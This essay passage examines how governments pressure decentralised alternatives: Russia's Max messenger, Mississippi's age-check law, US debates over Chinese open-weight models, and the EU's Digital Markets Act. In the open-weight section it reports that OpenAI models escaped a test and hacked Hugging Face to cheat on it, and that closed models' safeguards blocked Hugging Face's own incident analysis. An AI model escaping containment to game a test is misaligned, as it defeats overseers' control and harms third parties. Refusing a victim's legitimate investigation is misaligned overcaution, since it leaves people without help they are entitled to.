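WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal each depend on a central operator, which makes them easier to block than a network of many servers. To block a federated messenger, the censor would have to block servers one at a time or recognise the protocol. But the traffic would still pass through Russian internet providers, unless people used mesh messengers, and most of a user's contacts would still be on Max.

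Max also leaves its users more exposed to tracking than its dominance alone would. The security laboratory InterSecLab studied the app for nine weeks with real accounts, intercepting its traffic and checking the results against its code. Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026) reports that Max has broad abilities to track people and that VK can configure them differently for each account. Inspecting one user's phone therefore may not show how the app tracks another user.

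### Age checks in Mississippi

A government can harm a decentralised alternative without meaning to. Mississippi passed a law in 2024 that requires social networks to verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent for those under 18, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Such laws usually target the big platforms, which can hire lawyers and buy age-checking services. After the Supreme Court declined to suspend the law in August 2025, Bluesky blocked access to its app from Mississippi. It said that a small team could not justify building what the law required, and it objected to collecting sensitive information about every user.

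The block covered only Bluesky's own app. Other companies with apps on the same protocol could decide for themselves whether to block access, so the network remained available in the state, although most of its users relied on Bluesky's app.

Mastodon's developers, by contrast, said they had no means of complying, because they publish software and do not run the thousands of servers that use it. Each administrator would have to decide what the law required. This structure makes the network hard to shut down with one order, but it passes the legal risk to volunteers. A server with 500 members who each give $2 a month would take in $12,000 a year, and a single maximum fine would use up most of that. An administrator might reasonably close the server or turn away everyone from Mississippi, even if no official knew the server existed.

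Parents and legislators have good reasons to want protection for children, and small networks can be unsafe too. A rule could exempt services below a certain size, as parts of the EU's rules for large platforms do. That would help small servers more than Bluesky, which has a small staff but tens of millions of registered accounts. An exemption would also give growing services a reason to stay just under the limit.

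### Restrictions on open-weight models

The best open-weight models come from China, and in 2026 both the American and the Chinese governments considered restricting them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China set out the security case for restriction in detail in a joint report published in November. The report makes several arguments, which call for different remedies.

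The most serious case concerns misuse. In September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete working attacks on software by itself, about as well as an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The developer also cited breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public accounts, the attacker used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model.

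The committees also fear hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss, and dependence on suppliers who answer to the Chinese government. They compare the models with Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later spent $5 billion on replacing it. A model is harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename it and build it into other products. The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US security agencies made the same accusation against six companies in September.

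So far Washington has mostly chosen measures short of a ban:

| Date (2026) | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June | Adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which limits what Americans may supply to them | A government panel approved it, but the administration held off |
| September | A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in Congress |
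| November | Making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
| November | Licences for data centres that rent substantial advanced computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the June delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had still not listed any company over distillation, though there were moves to keep Chinese models out of public procurement. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) covers the bill, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the licences. The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb, which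 uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to disclose this on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the plan as a way to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

Disclosure and procurement rules address concerns about hidden behaviour and dependence. A power company ought to know what is running inside its systems. These rules do very little about misuse, since a criminal using a downloaded model will not disclose it. Even the Entity List may not stop Americans from using a model. Zhipu is already on it, yet the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July to investigate a break-in.

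That break-in is also the best recent argument for leaving open-weight models available. OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on it. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. The open model gave Hugging Face a fallback when the closed models' safeguards blocked the work, and it did not have to send sensitive data to anyone.

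Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign models but expects the supply to shrink anyway, because Beijing has its own reasons to dislike powerful models with removable safeguards. Stopping publication would reduce misuse more than punishing use would, but it would also deprive every user of an open-weight model of the newer model they will eventually need. The American chip licences also limit the supply of new models by making it harder for Chinese companies to train them, but they don't affect existing copies.

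Restrictions on use would also weaken the pressure on American operators. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model trails the closed ones by nearly twice as long as the best Chinese one does, so American businesses that had to give up Chinese models would immediately have a worse alternative to the closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from that whatever the government's motives were. Uren cites an Axios source who says the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months.

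### Laws that force an operator to open up

Governments can also create alternatives that an operator would not have allowed. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp on request. The first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, began connecting in November 2025. WhatsApp users in Europe have to turn the feature on before they can message people on those apps.

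There is little public evidence on uptake, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. Both services were little known, and people who never look at their settings won't switch the feature on. The law gives small services access to WhatsApp's users, but Signal and Threema, which already had users, declined to connect because they thought it would weaken their privacy protections.

The duty does not cover social networks. In July 2026 Riederle said that the law requires the EU to review periodically whether to extend it to them, and mentioned similar proposals in Utah, New York and the US Congress. An extension could help Mastodon far more than any improvement its volunteers could make, because people could leave a big network without losing contact with their friends.

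The Digital Markets Act has made Apple allow competing app stores on iPhones in the EU. If Apple removes an app from its own store, another store may still offer it, though Apple checks every app before it can run. This protection lasts only as long as the EU enforces the Act, and the US government has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules.

### What is left after coercion

In these cases, coercion has seldom shut down an alternative that could run without its developers. More often, it has driven away all but the committed users, or pushed people to a service the government had not yet blocked. These reports probably make survival look easier than it is, because a project that closed after one letter from a ministry leaves less to report than one that fought for three years.

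Losing casual users harms some alternatives more than others. A mixer hides each user among the others, so it offers less privacy as people leave. If 100 people have made identical deposits, someone guessing which one belongs to a particular withdrawal has a 1% chance of being right. If only 10 have, the chance is 10%. A messenger also becomes less useful as people leave. A downloaded AI model works equally well however many people use it, so a government that acts after the model is published can affect who uses it openly but not how good it is.

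Holding an operator in check takes many more people than keeping an alternative alive. A few thousand determined users can maintain the software and the skills, which others may find useful later. But they will not make an operator improve its terms, because losing so few users does it little harm. A government can therefore remove the check without eliminating every copy of the software, just by making the alternative awkward or risky enough that ordinary people and large companies stop considering it.

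Decentralised design gave Tornado Cash's users a good argument, but they also needed a court that could overrule the Treasury and a Treasury that obeyed it. Russians have no comparable way to challenge the blocks, and the company that benefits from them runs the messenger the government prefers. An alternative is therefore a better check on a company the government allows to be challenged than on one it protects. Government tolerance is not enough either, because Meta opened WhatsApp to other messengers only when a law required it.
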